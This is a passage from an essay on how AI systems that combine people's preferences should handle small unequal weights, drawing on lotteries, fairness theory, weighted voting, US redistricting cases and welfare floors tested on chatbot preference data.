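Randomising an extra weight would have a similar effect. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions that affect only Ana and Ben, whose gains are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. A fixed weight of 1.01 for Ana changes about 16 of the decisions, all in her favour. If the system instead tossed a coin each time to decide who gets the extra one per cent, it would still change about 16 decisions, but roughly eight would favour each person. The group would lose as much in total, but neither person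 would consistently lose out to the other. Removing the weight would be better still, if it can be found.

### Equal claims and lotteries

When two people have equally strong claims to something indivisible, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply picking one of them. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that Harsanyi's theorem can't account for this. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections* presents the problem with one kidney and two patients, each of whom gets a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Giving the kidney to either patient produces a total of 1, and a coin toss produces an expected total of 1, so an equal-weight sum ranks all three policies equally.

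A small extra weight is worse than this indifference because it makes the system always favor the same person. If Ana and Ben are the patients, and Ana's weight is 1.01 while Ben's is 1, giving Ana the kidney scores 1.01, tossing a coin scores 1.005, and giving it to Ben scores 1. The system gives Ana the kidney every time, and Ben's chance falls from the 50% he would have with a coin toss to zero.

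Harsanyi's defenders can reply that once the coin has landed, one patient has the kidney and the other has nothing, just as if someone had picked the winner outright. The coin's value must then lie in the chance itself. In some theories of choice under risk, a half chance of a kidney can be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. If a kidney is worth 1 to each patient and a half chance is worth 0.6, the coin toss totals 1.2 and picking a winner outright totals 1, so even a planner who only adds up the value of each person's prospects will prefer the toss.

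The philosopher John Broome gives a different reason for lotteries. He holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that people with equal claims "have been treated with perfect fairness" if they all get the same amount, however little that is. Taken literally, this means that destroying the kidney would be perfectly fair, though terrible for other reasons. A lottery is a compromise that uses the kidney and gives each patient an equal chance instead of an equal share. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, objects to this purely relative view of fairness, on which fairness itself does not require anyone to satisfy the claims.

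Broome recommends giving people with unequal claims chances in proportion to those claims. This would protect Ben from small errors. If the system wrongly treats Ana's claim as one per cent stronger, her chance becomes 1.01/2.01, or 50.25%, so Ben loses a quarter of a percentage point instead of the 50 points he would lose if the stronger claim always won. However, critics think it almost impossible to calculate the right chances, and the lottery does less good when claims really do differ. If Ana would benefit three times as much as Ben, he still gets the kidney a quarter of the time, and the expected benefit falls from 3 to 2.5 times what Ben would gain.

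A more limited policy is to toss a coin only when two options' totals are within some margin, say 0.02. In the near-tie, the leads with and without Ana's extra weight are both inside the margin, so the system tosses a coin either way and the extra weight has no effect. At the edges of the margin, however, a little extra weight can still turn a certain win for Ben into a coin toss, or a coin toss into a certain loss. If leads of every size are equally common, the extra weight affects twice as many decisions as it would if the higher total always won, but changes Ben's chances by half as much in each, so its average effect is the same. The policy helps most where exact ties are common, as with equal claims or votes.

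A fixed tie-breaker is worse than a random one. The loser of a single decision ends up with the same thing under both, but alphabetical order gives Ben no chance of winning, and he knows this in advance. Repetition makes the difference much larger. Over a year of weekly ties for the workshop, alphabetical order gives Ben no weeks, while a coin toss gives each person about 26, usually within four. Taking turns gives each exactly 26, so it works better than a coin toss when ties are frequent and similar. When some weeks matter more than others, people could save their important requests for their own turn, and a coin toss is harder to exploit.

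### A reason to fight over who builds the system

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more practical argument for equal weights in 2004. In the essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. One of his aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the system's initial design. If the builders' wishes get extra weight, everyone has a reason to want to be a builder, or to stop someone else from becoming one. Conitzer and colleagues raise a related concern that ad hoc ways of combining preferences may "create a basis for conflict" between groups or between the AI systems that represent them.

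This argument should appeal even to people who see nothing unfair in a slight partiality, but its force against a one per cent extra weight depends on what the system controls. The extra weight is hardly worth fighting over when it shifts a division only slightly, but it is worth fighting over when utility is nearly linear and the favoured person gets everything. Rivals also can't easily verify that a weight is only 1.01, so they may prepare for something worse.

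With equal weights, groups could still fight over who counts as a member and over the normalisation, which can change someone's influence by far more than one per cent.

### When people should count differently

Strict anonymity may be the wrong standard for AI. Conitzer and colleagues point out that it prohibits weighted voting, even though some people who give feedback may have more experience than others, and some may just be repeating what others think. Bachmann and colleagues add that an AI system can affect some people much more than others.

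Even a system that ignores everybody is anonymous, so Bachmann and colleagues turn to a further axiom, participation, which requires that stating your preferences never give you a worse outcome than staying silent. This is sensible, but it doesn't limit partiality. Adding someone's utilities to a weighted sum with a positive weight can only move the choice in that person's favour, so the system satisfies participation for Ben whether his weight is 1, 0.99 or 0.01.

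Expertise justifies extra weight only for questions that have correct answers, such as which playground surface causes the fewest injuries. Conitzer and colleagues cite the weighted majority rule of Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who worked out the best weights for such questions in 1982. If people make independent errors and a person is right with probability p, that person's vote should have a weight proportional to

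log(p/(1 − p)).

Someone who is right 70% of the time should then have about 2.1 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. Someone who is right 60.1% of the time should have only about 1.01 times that person's weight. But a developer would have to check about 240,000 of a person's answers to estimate their accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point. A developer who claims that expertise justifies 1% extra weight is therefore probably guessing.

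The system needs similar care when people repeat each other's views. If Ben says the surface is safe only because Ana told him so, the system should count their two statements as roughly one piece of evidence. But if Ana talked Ben into wanting a garden, he will still enjoy it, so his interest counts in full.

These reasons conflict with anonymity less than they seem to. Suppose the system gives 1.5 times the weight to anyone whose window faces the courtyard. Swapping only Chloe's and Ana's preferences may change the result, but swapping both their preferences and their windows would not. The rule is anonymous if each person's entry in the profile includes the circumstance that justifies the weight.

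Such a weight is non-arbitrary only if the circumstance matters to the decision and the system gives the same weight to everyone who shares it. Somebody should also be able to explain why the number is 1.5 instead of 1.2 or 3. Measured differences in noise or use of the courtyard could support a number. If they support only a range, the residents could agree on a figure within it, preferably before anyone knows which projects are up for decision. Bachmann and colleagues recommend settling questions about weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts. That council needs its own voting rule, and equal votes seem the natural starting point, since nobody has yet justified unequal ones.

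### What electoral authorities accept

Electoral districts are the best-known case of institutions deciding how much unequal weight to allow. Each district elects one representative, so each person in a smaller district has slightly more say. In New Jersey's plan, the smallest district had 523,798 people and the largest 527,472, so a resident of the smallest had about 1.007 times the weight of a resident of the largest. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the plan down by five votes to four, even though this advantage was smaller than Ana's over Ben.

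The majority used a two-stage test. The challengers must first show that a good-faith effort could have reduced the differences, and the state must then show that each significant difference was necessary for a legitimate goal. The challengers did their part easily, since moving a handful of towns between districts would have cut the maximum difference to 0.449%. New Jersey said it wanted to preserve the voting strength of racial minorities, above all in a district around Newark. The Court accepted that goal as legitimate, but none of the four districts with the largest deviations bordered the Newark one, so the goal didn't explain them.

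The state had also asked the U.S. Supreme Court to treat differences this small as automatically acceptable. The Court had already refused to do this in *Kirkpatrick v. Preisler*, a 1969 Missouri case, reasoning that any such threshold would itself be arbitrary. The 1983 majority added that legislators who know the tolerance will aim for it instead of equality. The speaker of New Jersey's assembly had testified that he set one per cent as the upper limit for plans, and the Court found no evidence of a serious attempt to get below it.

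Nearly thirty years later, in *Tennant v. Jefferson County Commission* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a West Virginia plan with a larger difference, 0.79%. Legislators had considered a "Perfect Plan" whose largest and smallest districts differed by one person, but it split counties, put two sitting representatives in the same district and moved a third of the state's population to a new district. The plan they adopted kept counties whole, kept the representatives in separate districts and moved only 1.5% of the population. No alternative with a smaller difference came close to meeting all three goals. The Court didn't require the state to say how much of the 0.79% each goal accounted for.

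| | New Jersey, 1983 | West Virginia, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between largest and smallest districts | 0.70% | 0.79% |
| Could the state have made it smaller? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the state's reasons explain the difference? | No | Yes |
| Result | Rejected | Accepted |

Under this test, a larger difference still needs a stronger justification. The Court also gives states more freedom with their own legislatures than with Congress.

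The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, does use fixed numbers. Its *Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (2002) recommends that districts depart from the average by no more than 10%, and by more than 15% only in special circumstances, such as protecting a concentrated minority. If one district is 10% above the average and another is 10% below, people in the smaller district have 1.22 times the weight of people in the larger one. The looser limit may suit a guideline for countries with different geographies, but large departures still need a reason under the code.

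Districts with equal populations don't guarantee fair elections. The 1983 majority conceded that its rule does little to stop gerrymandering, in which legislators draw boundaries to favour a party. An AI system could likewise give everyone a weight of exactly 1 and still favour some people through its choice of options or the way it normalises preferences.

### Three limits for an AI

The simplest limit for an AI system would be a cap on how far anyone's weight may differ from 1, such as one per cent. This is easy to enforce if somebody has written the weights down, and it keeps the loss in total utility below about two per cent. But it doesn't protect Ben in a near-tie, and in a vote even a tiny excess can double someone's power. A cap would also prohibit a well-justified weight of 1.5 while allowing an indefensible 1.01, and developers might treat it as a target, as New Jersey's legislators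 apparently did.

Another approach is to cap the harm to each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues study systems that maximise total welfare while keeping everyone's welfare above a floor. The floor could be what a person would get if the system chose at random, or a fixed share of the best that person could have got. They prove that the best policy under such floors again maximises a weighted sum of welfare, with extra weight for exactly those people who would otherwise fall below their floor. The same method works for groups.

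Here is how a floor would work in the near-tie. Suppose the system can use lotteries and must give each neighbour an expected utility of at least 0.25:

| | Chance of the garden | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, equal weights | 0% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| No floor, Ana's weight is 1.01 | 100% | 1 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.25, equal weights | 6.25% | 0.25 | 0.968 | 0.281 |
| Floor of 0.25, Ana's weight is 1.01 | 16.7% | 0.333 | 0.916 | 0.25 |

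The playground gets the remaining probability in every row. Without a floor, Ben loses 0.505 because of Ana's extra weight. With the floor, he loses only about 0.05, because the system can't choose the garden outright without leaving Chloe below 0.25.

The floor also creates unequal weights. In the original courtyard profile, it makes the system choose the garden one time in sixteen, as if Ana's weight had risen to 1.25. That is a much larger departure from equality than 1.01, but there is a reason for it, and Ben would get the same protection if he were in Ana's position. The floor would therefore pass a name-swap test, although an auditor who checked only for equal weights would object to it.

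Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors using the preferences of 2,387 people about chatbot answers. Standard RLHF, maximising total welfare, and a lottery over whose preferences to follow all left some people worse off than random answers would have. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose, mainly because of the few people the floors protected.

A designer can also set a floor too high. No lottery could guarantee all three neighbours 0.5, because only the playground reaches a total of 1.5, and it gives Ana 0.2. Floors also give people a reason to exaggerate their losses. Another version in the same paper allows someone to lose if society's gain is large enough relative to the loss. That rule would block the switch to the garden however public-spirited Ben was assumed to be, since he loses 0.505 and the group gains nothing.

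The third option is to require a public reason for every departure from equal weight, as the American courts do for congressional districts. An auditor would first show that the system favours someone and that the developer could reduce the difference in weight. The developer would then have to remove it or explain why a legitimate goal requires it. Ana's weight of 1.01 would fail immediately, because the developer could delete it without losing anything. The unequal weights that RLHF produces would be harder to judge, because a developer who defends them as a way to reduce the influence of strong preferences would have to show that the alternatives do this less well.

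Reasons are easy to invent after the fact, so this requirement works only if someone checks the reasons given. New Jersey's goal was respectable, and the judges had to look at which districts deviated to discover that it did not explain the deviations. The requirement also doesn't help with an unequal weight that nobody has found.

Requiring reasons for unequal weights seems the best general rule, because it can reject a weight of 1.01 and accept one of 1.5 when the facts support doing so. Floors are worth adding where a single decision can seriously harm someone, such as who gets a kidney or a job. A cap on the weights is more useful as a target for auditors than as a permission for developers, because it sets how small a bias the audit must be able to detect. The effort of ruling out a very small bias is easier to justify for a system that allocates kidneys than for one that chooses between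 a garden and a playground.
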